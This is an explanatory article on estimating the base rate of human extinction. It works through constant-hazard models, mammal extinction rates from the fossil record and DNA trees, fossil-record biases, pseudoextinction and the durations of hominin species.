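# Reference classes for human extinction risk: fossil species durations, Copernican estimates and the effect of technology

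## What a base rate for human extinction means

Human extinction is the death of all *Homo sapiens*, leaving no descendants. It has never happened, so nobody can count how often it does, but researchers have published widely varying estimates of its chance in the next hundred years. In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophe gave a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports in *Extinction of the human species*. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, which includes both extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about one in six. For natural causes alone, Ord's figure is about 1 in 10,000 per century, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

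The estimates differ partly because they answer three different questions and partly because they use different methods. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, concludes that no single method is best. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the most relevant data do not exist, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct.

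More than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. One way to estimate humanity's risk of extinction is to treat humans as one more species and start from how long other species lasted, which is known mostly from fossils. The other way is to use only how long humans have existed so far, some 200,000 to 300,000 years. The best-known version of this is Gott's rule, which uses something's current age to calculate the odds of how much longer it will last.

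### Base rates, reference classes and hazard rates

An insurer who sells a five-year life policy to a 30-year-old can look up how often people of that age die within five years, but can't tell whether that customer will. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the death rates of 2024 to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns. Of these, 98,027 reach 30 and 97,329 reach 35, so 698 die in between, or 0.71% of those who reached 30. If the policy pays $100,000, the insurer should expect to pay out about $712 per customer.

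That 0.71% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a group of comparable cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The group, here all Americans aged 30, is called the reference class, and a different class gives a different estimate. In the same tables the rate is 0.97% for men and 0.45% for women, so an insurer that compares a female customer only with other women lowers its expected payout on her by more than a third. Humans also belong to several groups (mammals, primates, the genus *Homo*), and philosophers disagree about which to use.

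The survival probability is the chance of lasting at least until a given moment. For the 30-year-old, the probability of surviving to 35 is 99.29%. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted until then. It is about 0.14% per year in the early thirties and about 6% per year between 80 and 85, when the number of survivors in the table falls from 58,997 to 43,776.

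The arithmetic of a base rate is the same for extinction as for life insurance, but the result deserves less confidence. An insurer with a million 30-year-old customers can count on roughly 7,100 claims because people die at different times and mostly of unconnected causes. Humanity is like a single customer, so there is no pool to average over. The species also survives individual deaths because they are spread out over time. In a life table of 100,000 people, only 2,116 reach the age of 100, so nearly everyone now living will be dead in a century, but overlapping generations will replace them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses this to distinguish individual mortality, which people can partly offset by having children, from extinction, which they cannot. A death rate for individuals, however high, therefore can't be converted into an extinction rate for the species. Extinction requires a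 cause that reaches everyone or one that stops births.

Some disasters have happened often enough that we can estimate a base rate by counting them. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% per year. For events that killed 10%, the rate falls to about 0.2%. No event has killed everyone, but that does not make the rate of such events zero, just as a driver who has gone ten years without an accident can still have one.

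Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event at the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of events in n past trials. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, applies the rule naively to the past 100 centuries, none of which brought a natural human extinction, and gets no more than about 1% (1/102) for the next century. Baum's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) works through another formula, 1/(3n), using 200,000 years of human existence instead of 10,000, and gets about 2 in a million per year, or roughly 1 in 6,000 per century. This is almost sixty times lower than the first result, mostly because of the longer record and partly because of the different formula. Neither number is an observed frequency.

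### The constant-hazard model

The simplest assumption about a species is that it has the same small chance μ (the Greek letter mu) of dying out in every year. Its chance of getting through one year is then 1 − μ, through two years (1 − μ)², and through t years (1 − μ) to the power t. If time runs continuously instead of in yearly steps, this becomes e^(−μt), where e is the constant 2.718…, and that is the survival probability. The chance of extinction is whatever remains:

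P(extinction within t years) = 1 − e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues justify this model by citing studies of many groups of organisms that find it a good approximation. At a rate of one extinction per million years, μ is 0.000001 per year. Over a century, μt is 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001. The survival probability e^(−0.0001) is 0.999900005, so the extinction probability is 0.000099995, or about 1 in 10,000. Palaeontologists usually state the rate in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). A million species-years can be one species followed for a million years or a thousand species followed for a thousand years each, so the rate used here is 1 E/MSY.

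For small risks, multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives roughly the same risk per century as the exponential formula, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the risk grows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction probability of 0.1% per year. At that rate, the shortcut gives 10% per century and the formula gives 9.5%. At 1% per year, the shortcut gives 100% and the formula gives 63%.

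| Hazard rate per year | E/MSY | Chance of extinction in a century | Average duration | Half of species gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1,000,000 years | 693,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 100,000 years | 69,300 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.995% (about 1 in 100) | 10,000 years | 6,930 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% (about 1 in 10) | 1,000 years | 693 years |

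The average duration in this model is 1/μ. If μ is one per million years, a tenth of species are gone within about 105,000 years and another tenth last more than 2.3 million. An average duration of a million years is therefore no reason to expect a species to end near its millionth year.

The formula can also be used to convert a probability over a longer period into an annual rate. If P is the chance of extinction over t years, the constant annual rate is −ln(1 − P)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. Ord's one in six per century corresponds to about 1 in 550 per year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this kind of conversion for engineered pandemics, using forecasts over a span of decades from a forecasting tournament. The resulting annual extinction risk is 0.00016% for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, and 0.02286%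 for experts in the subject, about 140 times as much. Both figures are based on the assumption that the risk is zero until the dangerous technology exists and constant from then on. With a different starting date, the same forecasts would give a different annual rate.

### What a constant hazard forgets

If a species has already lasted s years, its chance of lasting t more is e^(−μ(s+t)) divided by e^(−μs), which equals e^(−μt). This doesn't depend on the species' age s, so mathematicians call the process memoryless. At one extinction per million years, a species 10,000 years old and a species 5 million years old both have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in the next century.

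Human risk of death, by contrast, changes with age. If the hazard of the early thirties lasted for life, the average 30-year-old would live another 700 years, whereas Arias and colleagues give 50.3. The hazard rises through adulthood, so in later life each birthday shortens the expected remaining time. After birth, however, the hazard falls at first. Of 100,000 newborns, 553 die in their first year, but only about 12 a year die between the ages of five and ten. While the hazard is falling, surviving longer means facing a lower risk. Whether the extinction hazard for species rises with age, falls or stays constant is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether we can learn anything about humanity's remaining time from its present age.

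Memorylessness also assumes that we know μ. If we don't, a species' long survival can reasonably lower our estimate of its hazard, even though the hazard itself stays constant. Similarly, twenty heads in a row should make us wonder whether a coin is fair. Arguments from humanity's own age depend on this change in our estimate.

The rate does not have to be constant. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues let μ vary with time and replace it with its average over the period, so the survival probability depends only on that average. A few high-risk decades can therefore account for most of the risk over a longer period. For example, if the hazard is 1 in a million per year for the first fifty years of a century and 1 in 1,000 per year for the last fifty, the chance of extinction over the century is 4.9%, nearly all of it from the second half.

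### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Every species ends eventually, if only because the universe will at some point cease to support life. Greaves (2023) makes this point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* to explain why the disaster worth defining is premature extinction. It also means that a probability of extinction is meaningless without a time span, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on a stated horizon in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They count humanity as extinct only once the last person has died, so a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors does not qualify, and neither does the loss of the ability to reproduce while anyone is still alive. Forecasters often use a looser definition. The tournament behind the pandemic figures, for example, counted any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

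An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one kind, and Ord names two others, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns; a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent; and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed. In each of these, *Homo sapiens* might survive for as long as it otherwise would have.

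A species can also end without a catastrophe. Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*. A palaeontologist who found only the bones might still record this as the end of a species.

Species durations are evidence only about extinction, not the other outcomes in this list. Fossil mammals had no civilisations, and the long survival of our own species is little help here because, as Baum observes, civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. A base rate from other species therefore cannot measure the risk of permanent collapse or lost potential. Ord's one in six includes those outcomes as well as extinction, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

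### Natural and anthropogenic risk

Natural extinction risk comes from processes that do not depend on human activity, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Anthropogenic extinction risk is risk that human activity creates or greatly increases, such as the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The distinction matters for base rates because fossil species, and humans for nearly all of their history, faced only natural risk. Bostrom describes the new dangers as "threats we have no track record of surviving".

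The formula for zero failures gives a high annual probability for any recent hazard, because a short record without an extinction rules out little. Baum counts 77 years of nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 2022, which gives about 4 in 1,000 per year. That is some three orders of magnitude above the result for 200,000 years of natural hazards, but it is not evidence that nuclear weapons are so dangerous.

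Natural and human-caused risks overlap. ÓhÉigeartaigh groups natural pandemics with the threats that come from human activity, because contact between people does so much to spread them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention the possibility that a government mistakes an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates with nuclear weapons. Baum doubts whether the distinction is worth keeping at all. Humans don't cause asteroid impacts, but unless an impact kills everyone outright, the death toll will depend on food stocks, shelters and supply chains.

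The distinction is still useful for calculation because the rates of separate hazards add. If natural causes carry a rate μ₁ and human causes a rate μ₂, the total rate is μ₁ + μ₂, and the probability of surviving for time t is e^(−(μ₁+μ₂)t). Fossils provide evidence only about μ₁. If μ₁ is one per million years, a μ₂ of the same size would double the risk per century to 1 in 5,000, while a μ₂ of 1 in 1,000 per year would make μ₁ negligible. The fossil rate may not be a lower bound on the total, because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, modern technology, a worldwide range and a huge population may have pushed humanity's μ₁ below that of the species in the record.

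## How long mammal species last

Palaeontologists measure how long a fossil species lasted by subtracting the age of its youngest known fossil from the age of its oldest. Both ages are uncertain because researchers can usually date a fossil site only to a time unit, an interval of the geological record that may span a million years or more. For small mammals, van den Hoek Ostende, Bilgin and colleagues (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper?*, subtracted the midpoint of the youngest unit in which a species occurs from the midpoint of the oldest. This gives a duration of zero to species found in only one unit, and they left such species out of their averages.

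### From fossils to an extinction rate

An extinction rate is the number of extinctions in a group of species divided by the sum of the times each species existed. The table gives dates for six invented species.

| Species | Oldest fossil (million years ago) | Youngest fossil (million years ago) | Duration (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| C | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
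| D | 9.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| E | 7.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| F | 7.3 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

All six species died out, after a combined 15 million species-years, so the extinction rate is 6/15, or 0.4 E/MSY. Dividing one by the rate gives a mean duration of 2.5 million years, which is also the average of the last column. The mean is higher than the median, 1.5 million years, which half of the species exceed, because species A lasted much longer than the rest.

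The rate depends on which species are counted. Suppose collectors find two more extinct species, each at a single site, so that its oldest and youngest fossils have the same age. These add two extinctions but no time, and the rate rises from 0.4 to 8/15, or 0.53 E/MSY. Adding a living species whose fossils go back 3 million years instead lowers the original rate to 6/18, or 0.33, because it adds time without an extinction.

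Researchers often calculate the extinction rate over a fixed period instead of over whole lifetimes. Between 9 and 8 million years ago, species A, C and D existed for 1.9 million species-years, and C and D died out, which gives 1.05 E/MSY. In the following million years, A, E and F existed for 2.2 million species-years and none of them died out, so the rate is zero.

### Rates from the fossil record

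The highest commonly cited extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 E/MSY. Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues calculated it in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (2011) to compare today's extinctions with those of the past. They took the last known appearances of North American mammals over the Cenozoic (the past 66 million years) from the Paleobiology Database, a public catalogue of fossil finds, and sorted them into periods lasting 1 to 25 million years. To estimate how many species were alive in a period, they counted those that crossed each 100,000-year boundary within it and averaged the counts. A species whose known time range falls between two boundaries adds an extinction but no time, like the single-site species in the invented example.

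Barnosky and colleagues accept that their method may overstate the fossil extinction rate. They preferred to err in that direction because a higher fossil rate makes today's extinctions look less exceptional, so any excess that remains is hard to dismiss. As a base rate, however, their figure of 1.8 is more likely to be too high than too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite it as the top of the range and call it a median, but it is a mean.

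Another estimate is 0.4 E/MSY, which implies a mean duration of 2.5 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues credit it to Foote and Raup's *Fossil preservation and the stratigraphic ranges of taxa* (1996), but Barnosky and colleagues credit it to a paper from the same year by the palaeontologist John Alroy. Foote and Raup devised a way to estimate, from observed ranges alone, how long species really lasted and what share of them left any fossils. That share was between 60% and 90% for Cenozoic mammals and three groups of marine animals.

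Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take a much lower number, 0.165, from Alroy's paper, but it is the extinction rate for genera. A genus survives until its last species dies out, so genera last longer than species and have a lower extinction rate. In the data of van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues, rodent species lasted 3.38 million years on average and rodent genera 5.49 million, which correspond to rates of 0.30 and 0.18 per million years.

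Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, estimated a far lower extinction rate for species. They compiled the last known occurrences of the 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. Because a species usually outlives its last fossil, they used estimates of how often fossils form to date each extinction somewhat later than the last fossil. They fitted a model in which the rate can change at several dates. Before the first rise, which they place between 64,000 and 32,000 years ago, the rate was 0.039 E/MSY, implying a mean duration of 26 million years.

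This baseline depends on very few extinctions. With 6,065 species alive, the period before the first rise covers 380 to 570 million species-years, so a rate of 0.039 implies only about 15 to 22 extinctions. If another twenty small or tropical species died out then and no one has found their fossils, the true rate would be about twice as high. Andermann and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 0.249 for North American mammals over the whole Cenozoic, a period about 700 times as long.

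### Rates from the DNA of living species

Biologists can also estimate extinction rates without fossils. They compare the DNA of living species to reconstruct a family tree and date its branchings. Extinct species are missing from this tree. Young branches have had less time to die out than old ones, so frequent extinction leaves a surplus of recent branchings, and biologists estimate the extinction rate from the size of that surplus.

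De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, applied this approach to land plants and animals and found median rates between 0.023 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), for mammals, and 0.135. They concluded that the typical rate is closer to 0.1 than to the older benchmark of 1.

In 2010 the biologist Daniel Rabosky argued that researchers should not estimate extinction rates from evolutionary trees built from the DNA of living species. The standard calculation assumes that every lineage branches and dies out at the same rates. When Rabosky simulated trees in which the rates differed between lineages, the calculation failed to recover the true extinction rate. It treats a surplus of recent branchings as a sign of extinction, but a surplus can also arise when, for example, a few young groups are splitting quickly.

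De Vos and colleagues chose their data with such problems in mind, and their simulations suggested that errors in single trees partly cancel out across a large set. As a cross-check, they see no sign that diversity was falling before humans, and infer from this that extinction rates were below diversification rates, which they put at 0.05 to 0.2 per million species-years. But they define diversification as speciation minus extinction, so growing diversity shows only that extinction was slower than speciation. A group with 1.0 new species and 0.9 extinctions per million species-years would diversify at 0.1 while losing species at nine times that rate.

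The mammal extinction rate of 0.023 per species per million years is also hard to reconcile with fossils. It implies a mean duration of 43 million years, but the longest-lived small mammal species found by van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues lasted less than 17 million. Part of the gap comes from how species are defined. A fossil species can end when its lineage changes enough for palaeontologists to rename it, whereas a branch on a DNA tree continues. Rates also vary between trees. *Ignoring stratigraphic age uncertainty leads to erroneous estimates of species divergence times* (2019) uses an extinction rate of 0.1 from another mammal tree, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite rates of 0.219 to 0.359 for primates.

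| Source | What it counts | E/MSY | Mean duration (million years) | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnosky and colleagues | North American fossil species | 1.8 | 0.56 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Foote and Raup, or Alroy | Cenozoic fossil species | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 in 25,000 |
| van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues | Fossil rodent species | 0.30 | 3.4 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Earlier estimate cited by Andermann and colleagues | North American fossil species | 0.249 | 4.0 | 1 in 40,000 |
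| Alroy | Fossil genera | 0.165 | 6.1 | 1 in 61,000 |
| Andermann and colleagues | All mammal species, start of the past 126,000 years | 0.039 | 26 | 1 in 257,000 |
| De Vos and colleagues | DNA trees of living mammals | 0.023 | 43 | 1 in 435,000 |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The rates between 0.25 and 0.4 deserve the most weight because they describe species, cover tens of millions of years and do not depend on the shape of a DNA tree. They imply an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 40,000 per century for an average mammal species.

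### The origin of the one-million-year average

Popular accounts often say that a mammal species lasts one or two million years. The one-million figure was chosen more for convenience than on the basis of measurement. *Time that a recognized taxa in the fossil record lives*, an entry in the BioNumbers database, quotes De Vos and colleagues on how it was chosen. The fossil record suggested durations of 1 to 10 million years for organisms in general. In 1995 the conservation biologist Stuart Pimm and colleagues chose the shorter end, which gives a rate of one extinction per million species-years (1 E/MSY), and called it a benchmark.

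The 2012 article *Q&A* reproduces a table by the palaeontologist David Raup that gives average species lifespans of 1 million years for mammals, 1 to 2 million for Cenozoic mammals, and 5 to 10 million for marine invertebrates. The two-million-year average matches the top of the range for Cenozoic mammals.

Researchers who have since tabulated mammal species one by one mostly find longer durations. The review by van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues gives medians of 1.3 million years for rodents in the Siwalik deposits of South Asia and 2.4 to 2.5 million for artiodactyls (pigs, deer, cattle and their relatives) in the same region. The palaeontologist Donald Prothero found a median of 3.21 million years for large Cenozoic mammals of North America. Because these are medians, the means are probably longer.

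### Why the fossil estimates differ

Gaps in the fossil record distort estimated durations in two opposite ways. The last member of a species almost never becomes a fossil, so the known range is shorter than the true duration. Short-lived species are also the most likely to leave no fossils at all, and *On fossil preservation and the stratigraphic ranges of taxa* (1997) warns that ignoring this biases the estimated mean. For example, if species leave an average of one find per million years, at random times, a species that lasts half a million years has a 39% chance of leaving any fossil, while one that lasts 5 million years has a 99% chance.

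In the simplest case, the two errors cancel exactly. If the extinction hazard is a constant μ, a species that has just left its first fossil can expect to last another 1/μ, however old it already is. Its last fossil comes before its extinction, which shortens the range. But species that die out soon after their first fossil usually leave no second one, so ignoring single finds removes the shortest cases, and the remaining ranges average 1/μ again. Foote and Raup showed that when preservation is random and the hazard constant, researchers can recover true durations exactly, even from fossils sorted into time units.

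The cancellation fails if a researcher treats single finds as durations of zero, which pushes the rate up, as in the invented example. Foote (2000), in *Origination and extinction components of taxonomic diversity*, attributes many distortions of the record to species confined to one interval. Stricter selection lowers the rate because it favours long-lived species. Van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues required at least five finds per species, so their rodent average of 3.38 million years is probably too long for rodents as a whole.

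Fossil preservation is not random. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* (2019) reports that fewer than 7% of living primate species have been found as fossils, compared with more than half of the living genera of whales and dolphins. Bats make up about 20% of living mammal species but only 2.5% of the fossil species that Barnosky and colleagues counted. *Assessing Biases in the Mammalian Fossil Record* (Lyons and Smith, 2006) cites work on marine bivalves in which the species missing from the fossil record tended to be small and to have narrow ranges. If mammals with narrow ranges are also missing more often, and die out sooner, the fossil average overstates how long mammal species last.

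Newer methods estimate the gaps in the fossil record and the extinction rate together. *Estimating taxonomic durations and preservation probability* (1997) derived equations for this and tested them on Cenozoic mammals. The program PyRate, which many palaeontologists now use, treats fossil finds as random events and estimates how often they occur and when each species began and ended. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* summarises tests on simulated data in which PyRate recovered the correct rates with up to 80% of species missing. One reason is that removing species at random leaves the fossils of the others unchanged, whereas a missing branch changes the shape of a DNA tree. The tests are less reassuring about species that are missing for a reason, such as a small range.

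Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh (2018), in *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, used PyRate to estimate the durations of 107 extinct species of the dog family in North America, leaving out 23 that occur at only one site. The median duration was 3.69 million years. If durations follow the constant-hazard model, that implies a mean of about 5.3 million years and an extinction rate of 0.19 E/MSY.

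Dividing one by the median duration overstates the extinction rate, because in the constant-hazard model the rate is one divided by the mean, and the median is only 69% of the mean. Rodents come close to this pattern, with a median duration of 2.53 million years and a mean of 3.38 million, a ratio of 75%. Using the median gives a rate of 0.40 per million years, a third higher than the 0.30 that comes from the mean. In shrews, moles, hedgehogs and their relatives, the median of 3.85 million years is almost equal to the mean of 4.05 million. The constant-hazard model predicts more short-lived species than that, and the rule requiring five finds may be one reason for the shortage.

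The measured extinction rate also depends on the length of the period. Of 5,570 mammal species alive 500 years ago, 80 have since died out. Over 2.8 million species-years, that is a rate of 29 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). Over a single year, one extinction among 5,570 species gives a rate of 180, and a year without any gives zero. Barnosky and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. The highest rates were about 24 for 1,000-year periods and 693 for single years, but the most common value in periods under 1,000 years was zero.

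A million-year average combines many quiet centuries with a few bad ones. Barnosky and colleagues calculate that if the average is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, at most 6.3% of 500-year intervals can have had an extinction rate as high as that of the last 500 years. If the average is 0.4, the limit is 1.4%. The average is the right starting estimate for the coming century only for someone who has no idea whether it will be quiet or bad.

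Finally, estimates of how long species last depend on where specialists draw the line between species. In the gopher family, van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues counted 126 finds assigned to 50 species, and they suspect that other specialists have split the group too finely. Merging some of these species would lengthen the durations. Specialists can also make the opposite mistake and group distinct species together. The rodent *Phiomys andrewsi* seemed to have lasted more than 13 million years, until a revision showed that the later fossils, from Kenya, belonged to a different genus from the earlier ones, from Egypt. Estimates can differ even for the same group of animals. One study put the median duration for well-preserved large mammals of Europe and Africa at 4.5 million years, and Prothero recalculated it as 3.5 million.

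### Which species last longer

According to Barnosky and colleagues, species with small geographic ranges and small populations are the most likely to die out in normal times. During mass extinctions, widespread and abundant species are less protected and also die out.

Balisi and colleagues' study of the dog family gives a rough measure of how much geographic range matters. They divided North America into half-degree cells and measured each species' range as the share of cells with dog fossils in which it occurs. Alone, this share explained about 4% of the variation in duration among 77 species, just short of statistical significance. Adding it to a model with body mass and diet raised the explained variation from 13% to 21%. Even that may overstate the effect of range, because a species that lasts longer has more chances to leave fossils in many places.

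Diet has a clearer effect, though only on the longest-lived species. Balisi and colleagues scored each species' carnivory from the proportions of its teeth and jaws, then estimated the 90th percentile of species duration. It was 11.5 million years at the median diet and 6.8 million for species one unit more carnivorous on their index. At the 60th percentile, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Specialists in plant food also tended to have shorter durations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

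These calculations leave out three specialised meat-eaters that lasted 6 to 9 million years, so the true pattern is less clear-cut. In a University of Chicago dissertation on North American mammals of the whole Cenozoic, Smits also found that generalists outlast specialists.

The evidence on body size is mixed. Larger dog species had shorter durations, but size explained only 6% of the variation, and the effect was no longer significant once Balisi and colleagues allowed for similarities between related species. Among the Siwalik mammals, the small rodents had shorter durations than the larger artiodactyls. In Europe, however, genera of small mammals lasted slightly longer than genera of large ones, with medians of 2.4 and 2.2 million years. One suggested explanation is that small mammals survive hard times by hibernating or burrowing.

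Van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues doubt this explanation. Some of the longest-lived squirrel genera are gliders that do not burrow, and the mouse and hamster family includes many burrowers but only one genus that lasted more than 14 million years. Recent extinctions cannot settle the matter, because large mammals have fared worst since *Homo sapiens* arrived, and human hunting probably explains much of that.

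Competition between close relatives may affect how long a species lasts more than body size does. Van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues found a median species duration of 1.90 million years in the mouse and hamster family, by far the most diverse in their data, and 5.23 million years in the much smaller beaver family. They suggest that similar species living side by side force each other to keep changing, while a species with its own niche can stay the same for longer. But part of the difference may arise because palaeontologists use mouse and hamster teeth to date rocks, and so have studied these animals closely and split gradually changing lineages into successive species.

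Smits found that a species' ancestry and time of origin both have a substantial effect on how long it lasts. North American mammals of the Paleogene, from 66 to 23 million years ago, faced a higher risk of extinction than those of the Neogene that followed. Similarly, rodents and other mammals in the Siwaliks outlasted those of Paleogene Wyoming. The researchers who compared them noted that part of the Siwalik record comes from a time when the environment was unusually stable.

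## When a species begins and ends

The length of a species' life depends on where specialists mark its beginning and end. Humanity is 200,000 years old by some reckonings and more than two million by others. There is also no agreement on whether humanity would have ended if our descendants were no longer *Homo sapiens*.

### How old humanity is

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use four starting points for humanity: fossils from Ethiopia about 195,000 years old, fossils from Morocco about 315,000 years old, the split between our ancestors and those of the Neanderthals about 588,000 years ago, and the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago. Their upper limit on natural extinction risk is ten times lower when they start from the origin of *Homo* than when they start from the Ethiopian fossils.

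The Ethiopian fossils, from Omo Kibish, are probably older than that. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* traces a layer of volcanic ash above them to an eruption of the Shala volcano 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000. The fossils are older than the ash, so they are at least 211,000 years old, the low end of that range.

The Moroccan fossils, from Jebel Irhoud, combine archaic and modern features. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* lists the ways anthropologists have classified them, from a roughly 40,000-year-old African Neanderthal to an early *Homo sapiens*. DNA supports an origin for our species around 300,000 years ago or earlier. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* dates the deepest split between human populations, which separates ancient southern Africans from everyone else, to about that time. If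 both branches are *Homo sapiens*, their common ancestors probably were too. The estimated date of the split depends on assumptions about mutation rates and generation length.

Fossils give only a minimum age for a species, because nobody is likely to find its first members. *Parting ways* cites a statistical estimate that *Sahelanthropus*, possibly the oldest known member of the human line, arose 9 million years ago. Its oldest fossils are about 7 million years old.

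Another option is to date our species from when our ancestors split from their closest relatives. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, cite DNA evidence that the last common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals lived 550,000 to 765,000 years ago. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, puts the split at 694,000 to 825,000 years ago. But Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes separated from ours only about 350,000 to 500,000 years ago. The two populations must have interbred after they split, so the split has no single date.

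It is uncertain when the genus *Homo* began. Boston University's *Joshua Robinson co-author on a Nature article* (2025) reports *Homo* fossils 2.78 and 2.59 million years old from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia, which match no named species. Some researchers doubt that an earlier find from the same area, a jaw about 2.8 million years old, belongs to *Homo*. Without that jaw, the oldest candidates known in 2018 were about 2.4 million years old, according to *Temporal ranges and ancestry in the hominin fossil record* (Robinson, Campbell and colleagues, 2018). *An identity for the inscrutable Homo habilis* argues that even *Homo habilis*, usually counted among the first species of the genus, has more in common with the older genus *Australopithecus* than with us.

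Our ancestral line is two million years old and runs through several named species. Robinson and colleagues list 13 named species of *Homo*, 12 of which no longer exist. For comparisons with fossil mammal species, the better age for our species is about 300,000 years, because the durations of fossil species are measured from their first recognisable fossils. Using two million years is consistent only if a change from one species into the next doesn't count as an extinction.

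### Pseudoextinction

Pseudoextinction is the disappearance of a named species because its lineage changed into another species rather than dying out. Suppose a lineage of antelopes appears 5 million years ago, changes gradually and dies out 2 million years ago. Counted as one species, it has one extinction in 3 million species-years, a rate of 0.33 E/MSY. A palaeontologist then notices that the late skulls differ from the early ones and splits the lineage into two species at 3.5 million years ago. Each species now has a duration of 1.5 million years, and the record contains two extinctions in the same 3 million species-years, or 0.67 E/MSY. The split doubles the estimated risk per century from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 15,000, although the history of the animals is unchanged.

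Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, put this into an equation. If μ is the rate at which lineages really die out, the rate that palaeontologists measure is

μ* = μ + λₐ + λβ

where λₐ is the rate at which one species turns into another without branching, λ is the rate at which lineages branch, and β is the share of branchings in which the parent species gives way to two new ones. In the remaining branchings a new species buds off while the parent carries on, so no name disappears. In one of their simulations lineages died out at a rate of 0.16, while the simulated fossils gave 0.46, almost three times as high.

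DNA trees estimate μ alone. Silvestro and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement between DNA and fossils this explains by comparing the two kinds of evidence for nine groups of animals and plants. They found significant differences in six. Pseudoextinction could account for the difference in four of these, and in a fifth, the ferns, once the analysis allowed rates to vary over time. In the cats, hyenas and their relatives, the fossil rates were 3 to 18 times the DNA rates. Bears and dogs showed no significant difference, so the rate of 0.19 E/MSY implied by the durations of extinct dogs probably includes few pseudoextinctions.

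*The importance of phylogenetic analysis for the assessment of species turnover* (2016) examines species disappearances case by case in three groups of North American mammals from the early Paleocene, just after the dinosaurs died out. Almost 25% of the disappearances were ancestral species evolving into their descendants. If that share held for all Cenozoic mammals, the fossil extinction rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 per species per million years, and the mean duration would rise from 2.5 to 3.3 million years. The share may well differ in other groups and periods. In a hypothetical family tree in the same paper, counting every disappearance as an extinction overstated the true extinction rate by up to four times.

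The relevant rate for estimating the chance that everyone dies in the next century is μ. A century is about four human generations, far too few for ordinary evolution to turn us into another species.

### How long other hominins lasted

Hominins are humans and the extinct species closer to us than to chimpanzees. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures come from Robinson and colleagues, who report them as means, although the medians are almost identical, at about 600,000 and 950,000 years. The higher figure allows for errors in dating the known fossils, which lengthens most ranges at both ends. It doesn't account for undiscovered fossils, so Robinson and colleagues consider even 970,000 years conservative.

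The average duration also depends on how many species specialists recognise. It is 430,000 years for all named species and 500,000 excluding *Homo sapiens* and species found at only one site. It rises to 620,000 when Robinson and colleagues merge the species that many specialists doubt. For example, they fold three short-lived species into *Homo heidelbergensis*, which increases its duration from 600,000 to 920,000 years and removes the three from the average. Hublin and colleagues would hesitate to do this, because they suspect that the fossils assigned to *H. heidelbergensis* never formed one species.

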